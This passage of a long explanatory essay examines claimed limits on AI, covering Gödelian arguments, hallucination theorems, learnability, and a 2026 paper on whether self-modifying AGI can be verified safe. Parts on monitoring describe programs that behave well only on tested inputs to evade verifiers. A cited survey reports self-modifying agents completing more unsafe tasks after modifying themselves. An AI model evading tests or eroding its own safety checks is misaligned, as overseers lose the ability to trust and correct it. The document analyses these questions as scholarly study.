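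S may be wrong about every other program, and A may make any number of mistakes in other matters. To keep the reasoning rigorous, Charlesworth requires A's proofs to be formal proofs in a theory that includes Peano Arithmetic and some true axioms about programs. This avoids the undefined idea of "whatever mathematicians can prove", which causes so much trouble for Penrose's argument.

If S were an exact simulation of A, and A could prove all these things about S, then by the theorem A could also prove that S fails where A succeeds, so S wouldn't be an exact simulation. Charlesworth combines this with the computer scientist Donald Knuth's idea that we fully understand something only when we can express it as an algorithm. It follows that no agent fully understands itself in this deductive sense.

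This sense of understanding is demanding, because A must be able to tell, for each of infinitely many programs, whether S would get it wrong. Few people could do this for any software of much complexity. But the theorem passes the test for a fair comparison, since it applies to both people and machines. Charlesworth says explicitly that it doesn't show that software with human-level intelligence is impossible.

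### What would justify an exemption

Exempting people from the argument would require separate evidence, for example of a physical process in the brain that no computer could simulate, even slowly. Standard quantum mechanics doesn't provide such a process, because a computer with enough time and memory can calculate its predictions to any desired accuracy. Penrose accepts that he needs new physics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he argues that consciousness must arise from quantum processes and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics.

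Penrose also describes how scientists could recognise such a process. No single experiment can show that nature does something noncomputable, just as none can show that it is deterministic. But physicists could test a theory in other ways and, if it passed, accept what its mathematics implies about computability. He admits that nobody has discovered such a theory yet. If somebody did, and the process it described mattered in the brain, the discovery would support the exemption much better than Gödel's theorem does.

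Without evidence that people are exempt, we should assume that a limit on all information-processing systems limits people too. The limit may still be real and important, but it can't show that machines are inferior to people. Anyone who concludes from it that machines can't do mathematics would have to conclude that people can't either.

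## Comparing the claim's predictions with what machines have done

A claimed limit on machines is also a forecast of what they won't do, and by late 2026 machines had done enough to test several of these forecasts. When a machine does something that a forecast ruled out, the theorem still holds, so either the modelling assumption was wrong or someone read more into the theorem than it implies.

How much a success counts against a claim depends on the claim's form:

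| Claim | What one success shows | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No machine can do X | The claim is false | One success |
| Every machine fails on some instance of X | Nothing | A machine with a proof that it succeeds on every instance |
| Machines usually fail at X | Very little | A low failure rate on a random sample of instances |

### Mathematical insight

Many people take Gödel's theorems to mean that machines won't find deep proofs, because machines only follow rules and deep mathematics requires insight. As late as October 2025, *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* listed the Gödelian arguments of Lucas and Penrose among the serious challenges to the view that minds are computers, because these arguments suggest that human mathematical insight goes beyond any algorithm.

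Lucas's argument doesn't strictly imply the popular forecast. He claimed only that each machine cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, and a machine with that limit could still prove every theorem in today's textbooks. But if mathematical insight were beyond any algorithm, we would expect machines to be of little help with the hardest open problems.

The Riemann hypothesis, which implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be, was a good test because it was the challenge people had most often named beforehand. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that after earlier successes one could ask whether AI was just solving famous problems that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky adds that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035.

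On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. The checks covered three things that could have gone wrong:

- The file might have proved a different statement. Two independent comparison tools confirmed that its statement matches the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that Mathlib already contained, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).
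- The proof might have relied on a hidden assumption. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that all 175,187 modules compile and that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- A checker might have had a bug, or the files might have contained code that interfered with it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted the proof, and that they worked on an inert export and never ran the original files.

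In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a statement similar to the Riemann Hypothesis in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. For a count of primes up to X, it needs about √X links. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

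Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes how they did it. Others had tried deleting every part of the original that the final theorem didn't use, but that removed only about 8%. Sernau's team had Claude unfold all the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplify it, and divide it into definitions again. Claude replaced some steps with completely different arguments. It wrote all the Lean code, while the people gave direction and advice. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had already published a draft explanation of the mathematics by 22 November, which sets out the core argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises one of the argument's central ideas, which is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit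 on their size.

Other results from 2026 support the same conclusion. The Decoder reported in May that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that, for points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that if a map is given by polynomials and a certain determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomials undo the map. Checking a counterexample only requires calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that this check is extremely quick, but that brute force would have been very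 unlikely to find the example. His point about brute force matters because defenders of the forecast often fall back on the claim that machines can only search blindly.

The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced in September is further evidence of mathematical ability. But according to Hindustan Times, it settles a forced version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid, so it shouldn't count as a solution to the unforced problem.

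The forecast that machines won't find deep proofs is therefore false. Claude did learn from human mathematicians, and Alpöge chose the direction, but human mathematicians also learn from others and take advice. Claude is a program, so an algorithm produced whatever Claude contributed, including the length of the chain. A defender could still claim that the insight originally came from people, but Gödel's theorems don't support that.

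The theorems still hold. They guarantee that Lean's logic, if consistent, leaves some sentences undecided, but they never implied that the Riemann hypothesis was one of them. It might have been, because it is equivalent to the statement that a certain 744-state Turing machine never halts, and unprovable sentences often have this form. We now know that Lean's logic proves the hypothesis.

### Hallucination

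Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove a theorem about language models and then conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world. They treat a language model as a program that always stops and turns one string into another. A "ground truth" function f gives the only correct output for each input. The model trains on examples of f one at a time, which produces a series of states: untrained, trained on one example, trained on two, and so on. The model hallucinates with respect to f if every state gives a wrong output on at least one input.

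The proof is a diagonal argument:

1. List all the states of all the models under consideration as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. A program can produce such a list for a set that includes every current model.
2. List all possible input strings as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. For each i, let f(sᵢ) be a string different from the output of hᵢ on sᵢ.
4. Then hᵢ is wrong about sᵢ, so every state is wrong about something.

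A small change to the definition of f gives each state infinitely many errors. If f(sᵢ) differs from the outputs of h₀ through hᵢ on sᵢ, each state hₖ is wrong about sₖ and every later string.

The proof is correct, but f is an odd kind of truth. Suppose s₇ is "What is the capital of France?" and h₇ outputs "Paris". Under f, "Paris" is wrong. Xu and colleagues apply the theorem to real models because, they say, the formal world "is a part of the real world". That works only if real facts contradict a model's answers in the way f does, and the proof gives no reason to think they do.

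They could answer that f is a well-defined function and that questions about its values have true answers. That's right, but the models in the theorem learn about f only from examples, and no learner, human or machine, can work out an arbitrary function from finitely many examples. Xu and colleagues write that the theorem doesn't apply to a model with other sources of information about f, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Even so, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the result as an innate limitation "rooted in the very nature of computability", though it does mention that the theorem is about models in a formal world.

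The definition of hallucination also matters. Since f(s) is the only correct output, a model that answers "I don't know" counts as hallucinating unless f(s) happens to be "I don't know". In a side note, Xu and colleagues say instead that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that once it answers any question outside its training data, the diagonal construction makes that answer wrong "in some formal world". But this again requires choosing the correct answer after seeing the model's answer.

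Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. Their simple counterexample to the general claim is a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" whenever neither can supply the answer. This system never states a falsehood. Like the verifiers that may answer "don't know", it is sound but far from complete. It refutes the popular reading that every language model must make things up, but not the theorem of Xu and colleagues, under whose definition most of its refusals are errors.

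Kalai and colleagues also explain why real models do make things up, without any diagonal argument. They compare two tasks: producing valid statements, and telling valid statements from random errors. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can do the second task by accepting every statement whose probability is above a threshold. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

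Here the misclassification rate is how often the model gets the second task wrong, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. Pretraining tends to make δ small too, so a model that can't tell the right date from a wrong one will make many errors.

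A related, testable bound predicts that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A system can avoid these errors by abandoning calibration, as the database system does, and later training can push a model in that direction.

Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining hallucinations mainly on how people grade models. On most tests, a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

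"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer. If the threshold is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, a right one earns one, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is 95% sure expects to gain half a point by answering, and one that is 80% sure expects to lose a full point.

Measuring hallucination therefore requires at least two numbers, the error rate and the abstention rate. OpenAI published both for two of its models in 2025, using SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors. The newer model still made many errors, but the fall from 75% to 26% shows that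 computability doesn't determine the error rate.

A model can also be wrong about infinitely many questions and still give wrong answers extremely rarely. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title. Suppose people ask the first question on an infinite list half of the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that answers the first thirty correctly and all the others wrongly is wrong about infinitely many questions, but gives a wrong answer only about once in a billion uses.

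### Learning to be human-like

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under idealised conditions and wants to build such a system by learning from sample situations paired with what people did in them. She must find a program, within a length limit, that behaves appropriately in new situations noticeably more often than a random choice of behaviour would.

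The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be hard in 2022:

1. Someone can draw samples of strings, each paired with a 0 or a 1. Either some short, fast program predicts the second part perfectly from the first, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which.
2. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked on any source of data. Feed it these samples, with the strings as situations and the 0s and 1s as behaviours.
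3. If a perfect program exists, the method finds one that beats chance, and a test on fresh samples confirms this. If none exists, the test fails.
4. So the learning method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which researchers believe to be impossible.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in step 2. Dr Ingenia's method only needs to work on data about human behaviour, but the proof requires it to work on every source of data that a fast program can sample. A method could succeed on human behaviour and fail on other sources. The theorem is therefore about learning arbitrary functions from examples, and it was already well known that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn. The Dutch site Neerlandistiek (2024) states the condition directly, describing the problem as NP-hard "without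 additional assumptions on the class of models".

Guerzhoy shows that the proof works unchanged if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it more than a decade ago. The proof would even apply to deciding whether an image's average brightness is below a certain level.

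Human data has a lot of structure. A record of chess moves, for example, follows the rules of chess. Learning systems also have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter all over an image, and this bias helps them learn especially well from photographs. A proof that nobody can learn human behaviour efficiently would have to show that no inductive bias suits human data.

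Van Rooij and colleagues have some possible replies, and Guerzhoy considers three:

- The theorem doesn't allow completely arbitrary data, since a fast program must be able to sample it. Guerzhoy answers that this still allows data no human would produce, such as the outputs of cryptographic functions designed to be unpredictable.
- People can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes arbitrary functions. He answers that people have limited working memory and usually write down intermediate steps. If the data include those steps, learning may become much easier.
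- Dr Ingenia's conditions are idealised, so the real task must be harder still. He answers that van Rooij and colleagues made the task easier in some ways but may have made it harder in others, by requiring the method to cope with all kinds of data. The result is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

Guerzhoy emphasises that he hasn't proved the opposite. Learning from human data might turn out to be intractable, but showing this would need a separate argument.

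Companies train language models on text that people wrote, and the models predict and continue such text far better than chance. By November 2026, one of them had made essential contributions to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. These results don't contradict the theorem, because intractability concerns how the required computation grows as situations get longer, and success at today's sizes doesn't show what happens at larger ones. Companies also train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, which goes beyond learning from examples of human behaviour. But van Rooij and colleagues also used the theorem to make a forecast about real systems, concluding that any built in the near future would be "decoys" at best. The theorem can't support that forecast, because it gives no estimate of the computation needed for data of any particular size.

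Van Rooij and Guest also argue that AI models don't explain cognition. An article from Radboud University reports this view and compares the models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone understood them. Even a model that matches people at every task might not explain cognition. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which uses the dispute over the 2024 proof as an example, sorts such arguments by the kind of limit they invoke: uncomputability, intractability, unlearnability, insufficient capacity to represent something, or a category error. The tide-table argument belongs with the category errors, so neither these successes nor new ones are evidence against it.

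### The cost of a single step

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, use arithmetic instead of diagonal arguments. A language model reads an input of N tokens, represents each token as a list of d numbers, and writes its output one token at a time. They estimate that producing a token takes about N² × d operations, whatever the input means. They argue that the model cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than that. Their Theorem 1 states that a model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" when the prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N.

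Sikka and Sikka's own measurement shows that N² × d underestimates the number of operations. They ran Llama-3.2-3B on several inputs of 17 tokens and counted 109,243,372,873 operations each time. With N = 17 and d = 3,072, the estimate is only 887,808, about 123,000 times too small. The measured count is close to two operations for each of the model's 3.2 billion weights, repeated for each token. This part of the cost grows in proportion to N, and they leave it out because they assume that N is usually much larger than d. They are right, though, that the cost doesn't depend on what the prompt asks.

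Several of their examples don't exceed even the lower estimate:

- **Multiplying matrices.** The usual method takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. But the prompt has to contain the matrices, which have 2n² entries. For n = 100, that is at least 20,000 tokens, so N² alone is 400 million, while the method takes a million multiplications.
- **Counting strings.** Listing every string of k symbols from a set of n takes about nᵏ steps. Sikka and Sikka claim that counting them is also out of reach, but the count is simply nᵏ. With two symbols there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100, and nobody needs to list them to know that.
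- **Checking a shortest route.** They say that confirming the shortest tour of 20 cities means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. An exact method from the 1960s does it by finding the best way to visit each subset of the cities, which takes roughly 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or about 420 million.

Some tasks do need more operations than a model performs for one token, but the argument fails because that limit applies to each step and the model can take many steps. A Turing machine handles only one symbol per step, so by the same reasoning it could only do tasks that take one step. It can do more because it stores intermediate results on its tape, and a language model can use its written reasoning in the same way. For Llama-3.2-3B, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would add at least 64 trillion operations.

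Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, first because each step still does the same bounded amount of computation, which is equally true of a Turing machine. Their second reason is that models' token budgets are far smaller than many tasks need. This is a real constraint, and they cite research from Apple in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and writing them all out would exceed many models' budgets. But the size of the budget is an engineering matter and varies between models.

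Tools remove much of the constraint. A model can write a program of a few lines that prints all the moves, and an ordinary computer can run it. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about 21 hours to compile on a powerful machine, according to ITHome, so checking it took far more computation than Claude needed to write any one token. Lean did the checking, so the result doesn't depend on how much Claude could calculate in a single step.

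Sikka and Sikka partly concede the point. They write that their work concerns individual models and that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". But a model that reads its own earlier output and continues it is doing what a second model would do with that output. Their theorem is explicitly meant to cover agents, which work this way, but it holds only for a system that must answer immediately, within a fixed number of operations and without tools.

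### The opposite mistake

It is just as wrong to treat the successes of 2026 as refuting the theorems. Claude helped to settle whether one 744-state Turing machine halts, but the halting problem is still undecidable. A model that made no errors in a billion conversations wouldn't refute the theorem of Xu and colleagues, because it would still be wrong about a function built to contradict the model. Guerzhoy's example of SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, illustrates both mistakes. The general problem is NP-complete, but a particular instance may still be easy, and a program that solves a million instances quickly may not solve them all quickly.

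Lists of solved problems are also a poor guide to success rates, because people publicise successes more than failures. A machine's proof of a famous conjecture shows that it can succeed at least once, but to learn how often it succeeds, we would need to know how many problems it attempted and how they were chosen.

Machines can overturn a conjecture because nobody has proved it, as happened with the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture in 2026. Some claimed limits on AI also rest on unproved assumptions. Xu and colleagues list SAT among the problems on which current models must hallucinate, but they note that this depends on P not being equal to NP. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues likewise depends on Perfect-vs-Chance being intractable. If a person or an AI found fast algorithms for these problems, both limits would disappear, but the theorems of Gödel and Turing would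 still hold.

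## A 2026 impossibility claim examined from start to finish

Gumbau Mezquita's June 2026 paper on unverifiability relies on Rice's theorem, Gödel's theorems and Trakhtenbrot's theorem, and adds its own theorem about systems that rewrite themselves. It gives definitions and proofs that a reader can check, so we can apply every test to it. The second and current version considers first a fixed artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then one that changes.

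### The argument about a fixed system

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a verifier must handle either infinitely many cases or finitely many. If there are infinitely many, Rice's theorem rules out a program that decides the safety of every program. Proofs within a theory can't settle every case either, because a consistent theory with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, including some about the safety of programs.

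The paper uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 to address the possible objection that real hardware is finite, so one could check every finite configuration. The theorem concerns structures, which are sets of objects with relations between them, such as a group of chess players and a record of who has beaten whom. A first-order sentence describes a structure using words like "every", "some", "and" and "not", as in "every player has lost to some player". Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether at least one finite structure makes it true.

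If such a structure exists, a program can find it by trying all structures with one object, then all those with two, and so on. If none exists, the search never ends. *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* (Gurevich, 2023) explains that, as a further consequence, no program can list exactly the sentences true in all finite structures. If one could, we would run it alongside a search for finite counterexamples, and for every sentence one of the two would eventually give an answer. So no proof system proves exactly the sentences true in all finite structures. Gödel showed in 1929 that there is a proof system for the sentences true in all structures, including infinite ones.

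The usual proof turns a Turing machine M into a sentence stating that a run of M starts correctly, follows M's rules at each step and reaches a halting state. The objects it describes are moments of time and cells of the tape, and the relations record which symbol is in which cell at which moment. If M halts, the record of its run is a finite structure that makes the sentence true, and if M never halts, no finite structure does. A program that could decide whether any such sentence is true in some finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem.

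Kirst and Larchey-Wendling's *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (2021) gives a computer-checked proof. It starts from a different undecidable problem about dominoes that have one string of symbols on the top and another on the bottom. The problem is to determine whether copies of the given dominoes can form a row in which the top and bottom spell the same string. The paper also shows that the question in Trakhtenbrot's theorem is undecidable if sentences can mention even one relation between two objects, such as "x has beaten y", but decidable if they can mention only properties of single objects, such as "x is left-handed".

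The last step of the static argument is that checking some specifications is PSPACE-hard, even for one finite system. Such a check is at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input. Most researchers believe that PSPACE-hard problems have no fast general algorithm. Gumbau Mezquita combines the two barriers into a trilemma, the claim that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once.

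### The argument about a system that rewrites itself

The second half models self-modification as an update rule, which is a program that always stops and turns the text of the current version into the text of the next one. The main theorem, Theorem 7, covers update rules and definitions of "safe" that meet these conditions:

- What the next version does depends only on what the current version does, and not on how somebody wrote it.
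- A program that never halts on any input counts as unsafe, and the update leaves it unsafe.
- The update turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property, which is extensional by the first condition. The property is nontrivial because the never-halting program has it and the safe program that the update makes unsafe lacks it.

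In Corollary 4, Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if we know that the current version is. Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that eventually stops changing what it computes, and calls such a system narrow.

The paper also argues that supervision by a second AGI doesn't help, because the supervisor would need a supervisor too, and that every testing scheme of a certain kind certifies some system that keeps violating the specification. It concludes that verifiably safe AGI is "not an engineering target deferred by current limitations", and that safety and generality are in a "structural tension" where engineers can only choose how much of each to give up.

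### From no universal verifier to no verified system

The theorems of Rice, Gödel and Trakhtenbrot are correct, and so is Theorem 7. They show that no algorithm gives the right safety verdict on every program, on every first-order sentence about finite structures, or on every program that is about to update itself. Engineers who want a verifiably safe AGI have a different target, since they need to build only one.

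Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a universal verifier is different from a single verification. Corollary 2 begins, "Certifying safety for any specific, fixed finite structure is decidable", and the introduction adds that a general AGI can be verified "for one fixed structure at one instant". So the static half rules out a guarantee that covers every finite configuration, but not a verified AGI. Gumbau Mezquita thinks an AGI needs that guarantee because self-modification might produce any of those configurations next.

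Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't rule that out either. It covers all first-order sentences, whereas a safety specification is one sentence, and people can sometimes prove one sentence for all finite structures together. Suppose some people in a group outrank others, nobody outranks themselves, and if Ann outranks Bob and Bob outranks Cy, Ann outranks Cy. If the group is finite, somebody in it is outranked by nobody. If we start with any member and keep moving to someone of higher rank, we can never return to a person we have left, so we must eventually stop. This argument works for every finite size, but the claim can fail for infinite groups, just as there is no largest whole number. Programmers reason in the same way when they prove that a sorting program works on lists of every length.

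The claim about how much computation verification takes has a similar gap. PSPACE-hardness describes how the work grows as systems get larger, so it doesn't determine how much work it takes to check one system. The paper also states that some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure if P and PSPACE differ. That assumption rules out only polynomial time, and some running times fall between polynomial and exponential. The general number field sieve, a standard method for factoring very large whole numbers, appears to have one of them.

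The paper's example is chess, which has about 10^44 positions, too many for any monitor to go through. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will prove a chess program plays perfectly. But some other properties are easy to guarantee. For example, a chess program will never make an illegal move if each move is checked against the rules before it is played and replaced with a legal one if necessary.

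This also bears on the paper's reply to Melo and colleagues, who propose building AI from parts with proven properties and filtering its output. Gumbau Mezquita describes them as relying on exhaustive checks of finite machines that always halt, and answers that such checks can't cover all finite configurations. But Melo and colleagues mention exhaustive checking only to call it "decidable, though intractable". One short proof shows that their filter works for any model that always halts, whatever its size, so the guarantee covers infinitely many configurations. The filter judges one output at a time, so nobody has to search through the model's possible behaviours.

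The reply has some force. A filter protects people only as long as the system can't rewrite it. Melo and colleagues discuss self-modification mainly as a way to make a system stop, for example through a penalty that rises each time it runs. They would have to prevent the system's updates from changing the filter.

### What "general" and "complete" mean

The argument works only if "general" means the same thing throughout, but Gumbau Mezquita uses it in two senses. At first, a general system is one that can run any program. In Corollary 4, a system stops being general when it stops changing what it computes. A Python interpreter can run any program, so it is general in the first sense, but it can stay the same forever. A program that only prints its version number can do just one thing, but it is always changing if somebody replaces it with the next version every day. So even if the corollary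 were true, it wouldn't show that lasting certificates are limited to systems with narrow abilities.

Whether a system is changing also depends on how we describe it. Suppose an assistant keeps notes and rewrites its own instructions. We can call this a sequence of different programs. We can equally call the notes and instructions the data of one program that never changes, and whose next action depends on everything that has happened to it. The corollary forbids a lasting certificate under the first description and allows one under the second, although the machine is the same. (Rice's theorem still applies to the second description, but it allows proofs about one program.)

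The paper also uses "complete" in two senses. It says that first-order logic has a complete proof system but is too weak to contain Peano Arithmetic, and that stronger logics lose completeness. But Peano Arithmetic is normally a first-order theory. First-order logic is complete in the sense that everything that follows from a set of axioms can be proved from them, while Peano Arithmetic is incomplete in the sense that its axioms neither prove nor refute some statements. These are compatible, so an engineer can reason about programs in Peano Arithmetic without giving up a complete proof system.

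### A system that changes for ever and stays safe

Corollary 4 is false as stated, and a small example is enough to refute it. Call a program safe if it halts on every whole number 0, 1, 2 and so on, and always outputs 0 or 1. Let the update turn a program g into a new program that works like this:

1. On input 0, run g on 0 and then on 1. If both outputs are 1, output 2. Otherwise, output 0.
2. On any other input n, output whatever g outputs on n − 1.

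This update meets all the conditions of Theorem 7. The new program's behavior depends only on g's behavior. If g never halts, the new program never halts either, so it is also unsafe. The program that outputs 1 on every input is safe, but its updated version outputs 2 on input 0, so that version is unsafe.

Now start with the program that outputs 1 on input 0 and 0 on every other input. The next versions are:

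| Version | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

We can show by induction that version t outputs 1 on input t and 0 on every other input. This holds for version 0. If it holds for version t, then version t doesn't output 1 on both 0 and 1, so version t + 1 outputs 0 on input 0. On any other input n, version t + 1 outputs what version t outputs on n − 1, so its only 1 is on input t + 1. Every version is therefore safe. We have certified the system for ever even though it never stops changing what it computes, which refutes the second half of the corollary.

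The first half fails for the same update, because two runs are enough to decide whether the next version of any safe program g is safe. Since g is safe, it halts on 0 and 1, so we can run it on both. The next version is unsafe if both outputs are 1 and safe otherwise.

The paper contains a simpler counterexample to the first half. To show that its conditions can be met, Gumbau Mezquita defines "safe" as halting on every input, and chooses an update after which the program halts on no input except possibly 0. This update makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always outputs "the next version will be unsafe" is right about every safe program.

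According to the proof of the corollary, an algorithm that predicts the next version of a safe program would solve the problem in Theorem 7. This is a mistake, because that problem covers all programs, including those that nobody knows to be safe. One proof of the theorem takes a machine T and builds a program that behaves like a certain safe program if T halts, and never halts if T doesn't. The update changes the program's status only if T halts, so anyone who can tell whether the status changes has solved the halting problem for T. The program is also safe only if T halts, so nobody can know that it is safe without knowing that T halts. The difficulty that the theorem depends on therefore doesn't arise for programs already known to be safe.

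The corollary covers every update that meets the conditions, so a system that moves a 1 along a row can refute it, even if Gumbau Mezquita objects that the system isn't an AGI. We can also make the system search for proofs. The even inputs carry the moving 1, whose position gives the version number t. On the nth odd input, version t searches for t steps for a proof of the nth sentence of arithmetic, and outputs 1 if it finds one and 0 if it doesn't. The update reads t from the position of the 1 and adds one. Every version is safe, and the system goes on finding proofs of new theorems forever.

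A weaker corollary does hold, because some other updates are as troublesome as the paper claims. Suppose an update replaces a program g with one that, on input n, runs g on every input from 0 to n and outputs 2 if any result is 1, and 0 otherwise. For any Turing machine M, let g output 1 on input n if M halts at exactly step n, and 0 otherwise. This g is safe whatever M does, which is clear from its text, but the updated version is safe only if M never halts. So no algorithm can decide, for every program we know to be safe, whether it will still be safe after this update.

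### Supervisors and tests

The theorem about supervisors assumes that a supervisor of an AGI must be an AGI that keeps modifying itself. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor must be at least as expressive as the system it checks, or it will miss something. A proof checker doesn't have to be that expressive. It can be a small program that doesn't modify itself, like Lean's kernel, and the supervised system or somebody else can do the hard work of finding a proof.

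The theorem about tests, "universal evadability", is narrower than its name suggests. It defines a verifier as something that sees a system's outputs on finitely many inputs but never its code. For any such verifier, we can write a program that behaves well on those inputs and badly on the others. This is a correct and familiar point about testing. But Gumbau Mezquita adds that every verifier that finishes in finite time must be of this kind, since none can inspect infinitely many outputs. A verifier that reads the code doesn't need to inspect them all. For example, it can tell from the instruction "whatever the input, print 0" what the program does on every input.

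He also warns of a window in which a new version is already acting while the verifier is still checking it. This is a real hazard whenever a company deploys a new version before checking it. He writes that the check "cannot be carried out ahead of the change", but his own definitions allow it, because the update rule always stops and produces the text of the next version, so people can examine that text before anybody runs it.

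### The same argument about people

People can carry out any program with pencil and paper, and they change throughout their lives by learning. If a computer could in principle simulate a person, Theorem 7 covers people too, and by the reasoning of Corollary 4 only a surgeon who had stopped learning could have a lasting certificate of competence. Hospitals have no such certificate for any surgeon. They examine surgeons, restrict what beginners may do, keep records and then examine the surgeons again. An AI system might change much faster than a surgeon, and in ways that the examiners don't understand, which would be a good reason to demand more from it. But that reason doesn't come from the theorem, which isn't about how fast a system changes or how well examiners understand the changes.

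### The record of systems that change themselves

Milawa, a theorem prover described in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015), starts with a small kernel, 1,700 lines of the programming language Lisp, and replaces its own proof checker with a more powerful one ten times. Each checker accepts its replacement only after checking a proof that the replacement is sound. In effect, the proof shows that whatever the new checker accepts can also be proved in the original system. No checker therefore has to prove that its own theorems are true, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise.

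Davis and Myreen then used a separate prover, HOL4, to prove that the kernel accepts only true statements, down to the machine code that runs it. The proof holds for any use of the replacement mechanism, so it covers later replacements as well as the first ten. Each checker accepts proofs that the previous one would have rejected, so the replacements do change what the program computes. A weaker checker also certifies a stronger one at every stage, which the paper's argument about supervisors seems to imply is impossible.

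Milawa is still a favourable case, because "never accept a false theorem" is an exact specification and nobody has one for "never harm people". Agents built on language models also change in much less orderly ways. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that safety eroded along every path of self-modification that researchers had examined: changes to the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow. In one case, an agent that operates a computer through its screen completed 39.5% of unsafe tasks before it modified itself and 55.3% afterwards.

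The survey calls it an open question whether such a loop can preserve a safety property without human input. Corollary 4 would have ruled this out for every system that keeps changing, but the corollary is false, so the question is still open for real agents.

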